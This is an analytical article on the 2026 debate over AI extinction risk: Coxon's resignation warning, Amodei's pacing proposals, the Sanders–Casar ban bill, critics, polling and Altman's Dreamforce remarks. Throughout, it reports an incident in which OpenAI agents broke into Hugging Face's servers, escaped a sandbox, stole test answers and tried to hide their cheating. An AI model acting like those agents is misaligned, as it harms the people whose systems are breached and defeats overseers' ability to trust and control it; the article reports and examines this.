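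The change is at least consistent with his long-standing preference for concrete evidence over theory. In January he dismissed predictions that AI would inevitably destroy humanity as resting on a "vague conceptual argument", and complained that people who don't build AI trust clean theories too much. Six months later, he could point to an actual incident, in which agents at OpenAI attacked a company.

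Amodei has not moved as far as some headlines suggested. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept tests and audits, and let in embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and would pace frontier development more generally. The speed limits are close to the minimum Coxon had asked for in TIME.

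Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because he named no test result or incident that would convince the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### What the other chief executives applauded

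Musk, Hassabis and Altman all welcomed the September essay. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, presented this as a global call for a slowdown that was "gaining traction". It is unusual for the heads of competing companies to agree in public that their industry is moving too fast. But Amodei had made several requests at once, and a competitor could welcome the general idea of a slower pace without taking the much harder step of letting outside evaluators into its offices.

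Musk and Hassabis had both taken similar positions before. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter, with Yoshua Bengio and more than 1,000 others, that asked labs to pause for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. In December 2025 he said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. He presumably meant the whole industry, since he runs a frontier lab and could slow that down himself. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too.

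These conditions are a reasonable response to the prisoner's dilemma between the labs, but if every company will slow down only after the others have, none will go first. Anthropic's commitment on evaluators was useful partly because it had no such condition, although it committed the company to being watched, not to slowing down.

The political scientist Dave Karpf raised a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), where he asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and denied that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. The company was preparing to list its shares, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

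A slower race does tend to benefit the leading company, which gives outsiders a reason to want someone else to set the pace, even if Amodei is sincere. That benefit is weaker evidence against the slowdown itself, because a measure can be good for both Anthropic and everyone else. Amodei also asked governments to enforce parts of his plan, so on that point he and Karpf are closer than Karpf's headline suggests.

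### Calls for outside control

Some of the strongest demands from outside the industry came from people who rarely agree. Bannon said the public couldn't trust "tech oligarchs" to regulate themselves. Sanders objected that "a handful of the richest people in the world" were making the choices for everyone. Both men attended the same AI conference in September, and they already shared an opposition to data centers, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, also thought companies shouldn't oversee themselves.

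Like Jonathan Schwarz, who left DeepMind, they object mostly to the concentration of power. Someone with that objection would want public control over even a perfectly safe superintelligence, so calling for regulation that month did not necessarily mean agreeing with Coxon's forecast.

Others asked for international guarantees. Huamani reported that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place "before it is too late". Congressman Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Before Coxon's post, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, had asked Presidents Trump and Xi for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the race. None of these proposals necessarily includes a ban.

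Hinton warned that Congress had "a year max" to act, according to *Congress faces a crisis* (Pergram, 2026), published on 21 September. Members elected in the November midterms take their seats in January 2027, so they would have less than nine months before Hinton's deadline. The deadline reflects his judgement about how soon AI will become dangerous, and a reader who shares Erdil's much longer timelines will think Congress has more time.

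State politicians could move faster. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan. The Associated Press noted, in a report carried by Fortune, that possible presidential candidates were hurrying to show they took AI seriously.

### Sanders's ban

The strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was already public when Coxon resigned. Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced it on 3 September. The day after Coxon posted his warning, Sanders agreed with him and promised to introduce the bill soon. He and Casar unveiled it on 23 September.

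The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and it would pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. News reports often conflated the two measures. Once the rules were in place, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them. Casar told reporters that the bill would not cover all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

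A person who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would seek international agreements to ban it elsewhere.

The bill's biggest difficulty is its definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' first announcement described systems that "surpass human intelligence". But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That would cover AGI, which OpenAI's president believed the company had already reached. If he was right, the department might have to destroy GPT-6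 Astra.

Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, to change their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some current models can arguably deceive people already, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in July. A broad definition is useful because a ban that took effect only after somebody had built a superintelligence would come too late. But it makes Casar's assurance that the bill leaves most AI alone harder to rely on, and regulators would have to decide how much deception should trigger the ban.

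Sanders argued mainly from the companies' own admissions. He said that if their leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make AI more advanced. His office also quoted earlier promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development", and by Anthropic to pause if the technology got ahead of their safeguards. Casar added that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. This is a fair reply to Huang, whose proposal depends on companies judging those limits well.

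Several employees of AI companies backed the bill by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Someone who thought a wonderful outcome was much more likely than extinction could still agree with him, because they could object to taking the risk on everyone else's behalf.

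Even some supporters of regulation thought the bill went too far. Steinhauser gave its sponsors credit but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged another common objection, raised by many people including some in the technology industry, that a compulsory domestic pause makes little sense without an international agreement.

The bill had little chance of passing. Republicans controlled Congress, and its members had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. If Congress didn't pass it before the newly elected members arrived in January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

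## What did critics object to, and why did this warning spread?

Sanders based the case for his ban on what AI companies had admitted about their own technology. Many of Coxon's critics found such admissions unconvincing without supporting documents, and some suspected they were a form of advertising. Others believed the admissions and were angry that the people who made them kept building AI.

### No documents and no specific failures

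In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) called Coxon's post "vague, with no proof". Forlini wanted to see screenshots or emails, a project that somebody could shut down, or an example of executives ignoring a warning sign. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and asked for proof of specific instances of negligence. Axios also thought that outsiders could not check the warnings, but told readers to take them seriously.

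These demands would be fair if Coxon had accused Anthropic of breaking its own rules, but he said he had not seen it compromise safety. He objected to both companies racing towards self-improving AI at all, and he didn't need leaked emails to show that they were, because OpenAI's chief scientist had said so in public two days earlier. The companies themselves also disclosed the most damaging details of the summer, and OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face incident describes more specific failures than Coxon did.

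Coxon claimed that executives are more frightened in private than in public. An internal message in which an executive gave a probability of extinction would have been good evidence for this, but he produced nothing like that. Still, no document could have settled whether a future AI would kill everyone, which is what most readers wanted to know.

A month later, the campaign group Pull the Plug published a harsher version of the complaint, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), which said there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. That claim was too strong even in October, and four weeks later METR's assessment of Anthropic gave evidence of at least the early part of the process.

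### Whether fear of AI is a sales pitch

The writer Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that advertising AI as a possible cause of extinction could attract investors, because a machine that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful and investors will pay a lot for a share in it. Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Axios reported a related suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation because it would benefit them as the dominant companies.

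This is not a very convincing account of Coxon's motives. He gave up his unvested Anthropic equity. He kept his OpenAI shares, but he called OpenAI irresponsible and suggested a ban on improving its models, which would be unlikely to raise the shares' price.

The better critics, however, don't base their case on his motives. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Gary Marcus, the AI researcher who knew of no realistic extinction scenario, even defended Coxon against people who had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. But Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of such warnings has made the frontier labs richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time. This can happen just as easily when the warnings are sincere.

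It is hard to test whether they do, because investors may simply be responding to products that work. If the warnings are also meant to win over the public, they are failing. In late September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which only 26% thought the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Apparently, many people distrust the leaders but believe their warnings are sincere.

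Whether the suspicion about regulation is justified depends on the rule. A law that requires a large compliance department would hurt a start-up more than OpenAI, though the cost of computing power already keeps most start-ups from training frontier models. Limits that apply only to the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up. A ban on improving any model, which is one reading of Coxon's proposal, would preserve the current ranking, with his two former employers near the top. These effects on competition are a good reason to read a proposed law carefully, but they aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

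### Believing it and building it anyway

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport focused more on what followed if Hubinger and Marks were sincere than on whether they were. He took their posts to mean that Anthropic's staff were building what they considered a weapon of mass destruction, probably couldn't prevent its accidental use, and had no interest in stopping. Neither man makes the last claim in the posts Newport quotes, but both were still working at Anthropic.

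This objection would stand even if AI turned out to be harmless, just as a driver who sets off believing the brakes have failed is reckless even if they work. Newport doubts that AI systems of the present kind could cause extinction.

Anthropic answers with its founding argument that powerful AI is coming anyway and careful people should help to build it. If that is right, what matters is how much Anthropic changes the risk, rather than the 10% risk itself. To use invented numbers, if the risk is 10% with Anthropic and would be 12% without it, its staff are reducing the expected number of deaths by 2% of eight billion, or 160 million. If the risk would be 8% without Anthropic, because one fewer competitor would mean a slower race, they are adding 160 million. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and people whose jobs depend on the answer are badly placed to judge.

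History gives some reason to suspect that they are making the race worse. Seymour points out that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind. Concern about the race has helped create two of its leading competitors, OpenAI and later Anthropic. The argument also omits that most of the people exposed to the risk never agreed to let Anthropic take it for them.

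Newport proposes a narrower remedy than a general slowdown, which is for the labs to stop working on dangerous AI agents. He describes an agent as an ordinary computer program that repeatedly prompts a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude) for the next step, carries it out and records the result. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. The dangerous ones have hacking tools and few safety checks, use models without their usual guardrails, and run for days without supervision. Newport thinks the labs would lose almost no revenue by giving these up.

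That is probably too optimistic. A lab that gave up tests like OpenAI's in July would know less about what it was releasing. Much of what customers pay for is also an agent's ability to work alone for a long time. Training that helps an agent persist with a programming job for a day may help it persist with a break-in too. But Newport is right that labs choose which abilities to train, and "AI is coming anyway" doesn't justify every choice they make.

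### Other dangers, and the harm AI already does

Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous was easy to criticize. Gizmodo mentioned a war involving a nuclear power and greenhouse gas emissions. Whether AI ranks above these depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction, which Coxon did not give. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. Someone who thinks the chance is zero will rank extinction from AI below any real danger. The calculation is also easy to abuse, because with so many possible deaths, even a tiny, invented probability produces an alarming result.

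Other critics said that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. The science writer Philip Ball made this complaint in the headline of his 14 September article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), as did others that month. Jones gave copyright theft as an example of the everyday harm that such talk can hide.

Politicians and journalists have limited time, so this could happen, but there is little sign of it among the public. In late September, about eight in ten American adults told pollsters it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to make protecting workers a priority (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to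 do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Some remedies would also help with both. For example, an outside evaluator working inside a lab could report copyright violations as well as a model that had escaped from its sandbox.

### What the technical sceptics argued

Marcus wrote the most direct reply to Coxon's prediction in September. He presumes superintelligence will exist eventually, but he does not think machines are trying to take over or will do so soon. Even if they did, he argues, someone would still have to explain how motive and high intelligence lead to the death of every human. He thinks the best attempt at that explanation so far is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he found that part of the book weak. He also complains that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about how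 wars work.

A common reply is that a beginner can't predict how a chess grandmaster will win, only that the grandmaster will. The comparison helps explain why nobody can give the details, but chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI in a data center would start without hands or factories. Marcus is right to question this step, though his argument is much weaker against the fear of losing control of AI.

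Seymour's technical objection is that an LLM has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He says researchers describe it as having goals because this helps them predict what it will do, but then slip into treating those goals as real causes that could generate further goals, such as staying switched on. He adds that a model is a fixed function that does not actively persist over time.

Newport's description of agents answers some of this. The program around the model keeps a record and prompts the model for each next step, so the whole system can persist even if the model can't. July's agents persisted in this way, and their lack of an inner life did not make Hugging Face's servers any safer. But Seymour's doubt is partly fair, because nobody has yet shown a model with a lasting aim of its own.

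Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, questions whether AI research could accelerate out of control. He was responding to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's work AI now does. He argues that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that automating tasks is not the same as automating the whole research process. He adds that even automating the whole process might not speed up progress, and that faster progress might not lead to an intelligence explosion.

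Narayanan has evidence for some of these distinctions. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies still need software engineers, contrary to expectations that AI would make them obsolete, and release software only moderately faster. In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers using similar models will tend to have similar ideas. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks, and to remain a bottleneck.

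METR's findings at Anthropic count against one part of this argument, because automation there already seems to have sped up progress. It has not yet replaced the people, so Narayanan's doubts about the later steps still stand. He also wants to protect the human bottleneck as a safeguard, and thinks research in which AI improves itself without people would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used. That is close to the minimum Coxon asked for, although the two men disagree about how near the danger is. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, sets out the broader view behind these doubts. It treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, with large effects but no will of its own.

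Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter. He had "zero concerns" about extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun now has his own AI company, AMI Labs, so anyone who trusts Anthropic's staff less because they own shares should also trust him somewhat less.

Ball went further in October and questioned why journalists treated the industry's staff as the experts at all. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Marcus more usefully accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the labs think, but not as an expert on the wider world.

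### Earlier resignations

A number of researchers had left frontier labs with warnings before Coxon did. Most were more senior than he was, but far fewer people saw what they wrote. Lichtenberg compares several of them.

| Who left | When | What they said | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | May 2023 | General AI might arrive much sooner than he had thought | None given; he spoke to a newspaper |
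| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 150 million in two days |

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also left in May 2024 after disputes about safety. Lichtenberg overstates the resemblance when he calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Leike complained about one company's priorities, while Coxon wrote that everyone might die and gave a date. Sharma's post is the better comparison because he left the same company as Coxon only seven months earlier, and the two view counts cover about the same length of time. By those counts, Coxon's post had about 150 times as many views.

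A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views. Forlini's figure of 150 million is for the thread's opening post, in which Coxon announced his resignation. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that the post that mentioned the end of the decade had 24.1 million views on the same day. Hubinger's reply already had 37.2 million. More people on X may therefore have seen a senior researcher agree that AI could kill everyone than saw Coxon's original sentence, although many millions must have come across that sentence in the news.

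### Why this warning spread further

Hubinger's reply is probably the best single explanation for why the warning spread. He posted it 83 minutes after the sentence he was endorsing, while still in charge of alignment science at the company Coxon had just left. It was harder to dismiss a departing employee as bitter or mistaken when a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Lichtenberg lists Hubinger's support among the few concrete differences from the earlier cases. Publicity also helped. The Wall Street Journal had the story before Coxon posted it, he started giving interviews the same day, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

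Forlini first points to the Hugging Face break-in, which gave people a real example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The timing fits, since Sharma had posted five months before the break-in. But "Pacing the Frontier" also followed the break-in, and politicians reacted much less strongly to it than to Coxon's warning. The break-in probably made people readier to believe Coxon, but it can't fully explain the reaction. His message was also simpler than the paper's request for tools that might one day slow AI down.

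Many Americans were already angry with the industry about its data centers. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 65% opposed having one built in their community, with electricity costs and water use among the main reasons. Later polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov found that at least 71% opposed a local data center. Opinion moved from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, according to three organisations Lichtenberg cites. Coxon posted his warning months after that shift, whereas Sharma had posted while it was happening.

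People who fear higher electricity bills may well enjoy sharing a post in which an insider calls AI companies irresponsible, even if they don't fear extinction. Jobs were another source of hostility. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported that 30% described themselves as angry about AI by August, up from 19% in late 2024.

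There was only one Coxon post, and all of these conditions held at once, so nobody can say how far it would have spread without any one of them. Luck probably mattered too, since a post that happens to reach a few large accounts in its first hour can spread widely while a similar one gets little attention.

### How an availability cascade works

Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade describes how a belief can keep spreading once it has started. It builds on a common mental shortcut, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

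1. Somebody states a belief in a form that is easy to remember, such as "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".
2. People who have heard it can easily bring it to mind, so the danger seems more likely to them.
3. Some of them repeat it, because they find it convincing or because they don't want to seem careless about something that others take seriously.
4. The repetition makes the belief easier to bring to mind for everyone who sees it, and more people repeat it in turn.

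Lichtenberg also describes an information cascade, in which people set aside their own judgment because so many others seem to agree. The tenth researcher to support Coxon might have had doubts but reasonably assumed that the first nine knew something the tenth didn't. The eleventh would then have seen ten supporters, even though the tenth's support added no information.

A cascade can amplify a true belief as readily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he was wrong. It would be evidence that he was right only if true warnings were more likely to spread than false ones. Suppose a reader gives a warning a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that it went viral. If true and false warnings are equally likely to go viral, the odds don't change. If true warnings are twice as likely to, the odds rise to 2 to 19, a probability of about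 9.5%.

True warnings might spread further because informed colleagues are more likely to endorse them. But if a reader has already taken Hubinger's endorsement into account, the 150 million views it helped the post reach are not additional evidence. By the same reasoning, reaching only a million views did not make Sharma's warning less credible.

### What Americans thought afterwards

Pollsters soon asked about extinction directly. In the Politico poll, published on 16 September, about two thirds of more than 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters. Of all respondents, 17% were "almost certain" that it could. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither question asked for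 a probability, so these figures don't show that most Americans expect AI to kill everyone.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. Politico found that 48% wanted to pause development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Rules had much broader support, with 86% telling Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

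There is little evidence that Coxon changed many minds about AI in general. The AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders report surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast. In May, 71% had said so in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Almost a year before Coxon's post, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the subject.

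Those surveys used different questions and samples, so small differences between them mean little. Quinnipiac's polls are easier to compare because they asked the same question before and after the warning. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53% did. Coxon seems to have reached a public that was already worried. But the question is about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

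## What did Altman say at Dreamforce, and was he answering Coxon?

Altman was answering his interviewer more than Coxon. Marc Benioff of Salesforce interviewed him on stage at Dreamforce on 15 September 2026 and asked what was behind the past few days. Coxon had resigned a week earlier and Amodei had published his essay three days earlier, so the question covered both. Altman said the world was "right to be afraid", but he had most likely just been describing the fear that a few AI companies could gain too much power, whereas Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone.

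### What "this" meant

Altman's full sentence was "I think the world is right to be afraid of this", and reports disagree about what "this" referred to. According to Constantin (2026), in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*, he had just described a real fear that some AI companies "could get too much power", exert undue influence on the economy and "push a worldview out on people".

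A long Chinese account, 钛媒体's *Altman 对话 Benioff* ("Altman in conversation with Benioff"), gives the remarks in the same order. Altman said accidents with new technology were unavoidable, rejected the idea that technology is neutral, turned to the power of AI companies, and then said the world had a right to be afraid. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'the world is right to be afraid'* (Moore, 2026), published the same day, also ties the fear to "AI influence" in its headline.

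Martin puts a different sentence directly before the line about being afraid. In it, Altman says it no longer takes as much imagination to see "how this could go wrong". In that order, "this" seems to mean AI going wrong in general. But "he said" separates the two quotations, and journalists often join remarks from different parts of a talk that way. 赵's article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望* ("Altman: the AI industry can handle safety risks, and the way the media report them is disappointing"), places the line in a passage about AI's dangers, next to a remark about accidents.

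Altman was most likely talking about power, because Constantin and 钛媒体 agree on what he was discussing immediately beforehand. He would probably have called the fear of losing control justified too, since he named loss of control elsewhere in the conversation as one of two big challenges. But the quotation is poor evidence that he thinks people are right to fear extinction.

The two dangers can require different remedies. Better alignment makes loss of control less likely, but it also gives whoever owns the system a more dependable tool.

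### What he told Benioff about accidents

Altman explained the past few days by saying that people had long talked about the risks of AI, but the models had come further and faster than they expected. According to Constantin, he said the model behind the first ChatGPT "could barely carry on a conversation", whereas models now write complicated software and prove Millennium Prize problems. He then said one challenge was "a loss of control accident" or something else going seriously wrong, and the other was too much concentration of power.

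Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the worst accident OpenAI had seen, and treated it as a failure of alignment. According to 钛媒体, he admitted that OpenAI had not taught its models that they must not escape, break in or steal the answers, however hard they were told to aim for the top score. That was candid, but OpenAI's own account in August had described a more serious fault, a training run that rewarded agents for probing the systems around them.

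Constantin also reports that Altman described the model responsible as an older one. It was presumably older than the models OpenAI had by September, but the one that did most of the damage was a research model more capable than anything the company had released at the time. A listener could easily have concluded that OpenAI no longer had the problem.

Altman argued that some accidents are unavoidable and that companies should report them openly. Accounts differ on who compared AI with aviation. 赵 credits Altman, who reportedly said that flying became safe through accumulated experience, federal oversight and a culture of reporting accidents. 钛媒体 says Benioff offered aviation as a model and Altman did not address it directly. Both accounts could be partly right if Benioff made the comparison and Altman later returned to the part about reporting. If Altman did mention federal oversight, the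 comparison supports regulation at least as much as trusting the companies.

He also worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download. He did not want to stop them, but he thought open models that could do serious damage were not far off, and he expected huge cyber threats as a result. He gave no date and did not define "serious damage". 钛媒体 objects that the model that escaped in July was closed. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks closed models are safe, but Altman still has a point, because OpenAI could cut off access to its model, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

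The same incident showed how open models can help defenders. According to 钛媒体, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, but safeguards that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker blocked the work. Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese open model on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 logged events. Altman told the audience that Hugging Face had also asked one of OpenAI's competitors for a security model and not received it.

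He used social media as an example to show that technology is not neutral. He thought short videos were dangerous, though not inherently evil, and said parents, companies and governments shared the responsibility. He said he enjoyed the videos but would not let his child watch them.

Much of the rest of Altman's remarks was more cheerful. 赵 reports that he was very confident that his company and the industry could develop AI safely, and disappointed with how the subject was being covered. He described a third wave of AI, after chatbots and coding agents, in which AI takes on people's work without being asked, and said the industry had only begun to develop useful products. He was speaking to business customers at a software company's conference, so he had an obvious reason to reassure them.

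### Safety that does not depend on rivals

Altman disagreed most clearly with other AI companies about conditional promises. According to 钛媒体, he complained that some companies say they will be responsible only if the others are too. He called this part of the problem, because the public would rather know that a company will do the safe thing unconditionally.

This criticism was reasonable, but OpenAI does not fully meet the standard it implies. According to Pachocki, the company pursues recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier, so its rivals still influence which risks it takes.

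Altman also told Benioff that companies would "slow down or stop" if they could not keep "alignment and safety way ahead of capabilities", according to Martin. Taken literally, this is a strong promise. If Pachocki and Hubinger were right about the state of alignment, it is hard to see how safety could be "way ahead" in September 2026. Altman probably meant something looser, but he gave no test that outsiders could use to tell when companies should slow down or stop.

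Altman also said the world should trust that AI companies will "do the right thing because it's the right thing" and because "we feel the magnitude of this". Martin's headline presented this as a request to trust AI companies now, which is the natural reading of the sentence by itself. In 钛媒体's account, it comes alongside the complaint about conditional promises, which suggests another meaning, that people *ought to be able to* trust a company to be careful whatever its competitors do. On that reading, he was setting a standard for the industry. He was also vouching for it, since he said, "We will get it right."

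### What he had been saying since July

Altman had already said most of this elsewhere, some of it before Coxon resigned.

Late in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Altman still expected superintelligence to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Fortune, 2026). By the end of the month he was also calling for the industry to pace itself. Park (2026), in *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development After OpenAI's Own Model Broke Into* Hugging Face, treats this as a reversal, because Altman had dismissed a public letter on AI development in 2023. Park adds that Altman wanted the industry to regulate itself, while Amodei wanted mandatory testing. Altman had changed his mind about speed, but not necessarily about superintelligence, since someone who expects great benefits from a technology has good reason to want it to arrive safely.

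Altman had publicly voiced his worry about concentrated power by 23 August, more than two weeks before Coxon's post. He told the podcaster David Senra that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else with no say in how it changes society. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered...* (2026).

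On 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Altman gave an interview that covered both dangers. He said that people "should run the future, not AI", that OpenAI did not want to be the only company, and that "caution, care is extremely warranted". He based the call for caution on how fast models were improving, not on the Hugging Face incident alone. He also wanted to avoid "doomerism", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). In the same interview, five days before Coxon accused him of racing, he said he expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

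Four days later, Altman told Axios that AI would be good for start-ups. He argued that software for a few thousand users had never justified the cost of engineers, but that many new products become worth making if software now costs almost nothing to write. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* compared the two interviews. His statements are consistent, because the same system can write cheap software and be hard to control. But the contrast helps explain why people who heard different parts of his remarks at Dreamforce formed such different impressions.

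After Coxon's post, Altman moved closer to Amodei's position. According to 钛媒体, he supported Amodei's 12 September essay on X within hours and promised that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. This commitment was more substantial than anything he reportedly said at Dreamforce, because evaluators can find things that a company would rather not announce.

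He then described "two ways AI progress could go very badly" in another post on X. The first was that humans lose control of AI, which he called "unacceptable". The second was that one person, company or country gains enormous power and uses AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported on 14 September that he wanted the world to find a "narrow middle path" between the two. The next day he repeated his post almost phrase for phrase to Benioff, talking about companies that might "push a worldview out on people" and about "a sort of narrow path".

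### Whether these were his first public remarks since the post

Altman's remarks at Dreamforce were not his first public comments after Coxon's post went viral. He had posted on X about Amodei's essay on 12 September, and about the two dangers by 14 September. Martin nevertheless called the remarks his "first public comments" since Coxon's post went viral and, according to Constantin, the BBC reported that it was the first time he had spoken publicly.

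The BBC's wording can't be defended on the grounds that a post is not speech, because Altman had also given a long spoken interview. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) appeared at 12:20 pm Eastern time (9:20 am in San Francisco) on 15 September, and Altman did not go on stage until after that day's opening keynote. On 12 September, Fortune had also published two articles on his views, one about a safety pact between AI companies and one about a treaty between the United States and China. At most, Dreamforce was the first time he had spoken live in front of an audience since Coxon resigned.

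Altman had been talking about the subject for days before he met Benioff, and by then he had a settled position to repeat. If he had said nothing for a week and then declared that the world is right to be afraid, he would have seemed to be responding to Coxon's warning.

The Fortune interview probably contains Altman's most direct reaction to the week of Coxon's post. The interviewer opened by mentioning "a wild week of news". Altman answered that "a lot more people are grappling with the issues in front of us", that he was mostly grateful for this, and that the conversation was overdue. He did not say in that answer whether Coxon was right.

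### Coxon, Amodei or Benioff

The case for treating Altman's Dreamforce remarks as a reply to Coxon rests mainly on timing. Coxon's post had 159 million views, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), so Altman certainly knew about it, and Benioff's question covered the days when everybody was discussing it. But none of the best-known quotations mentions Coxon, and the fear Altman called justified was one he had raised in August. Martin's article, which links the remarks to Coxon, also misattributes Hubinger's phrase "kill all humans" to him, so readers could wrongly conclude that Coxon said it and that Altman then called that fear justified.

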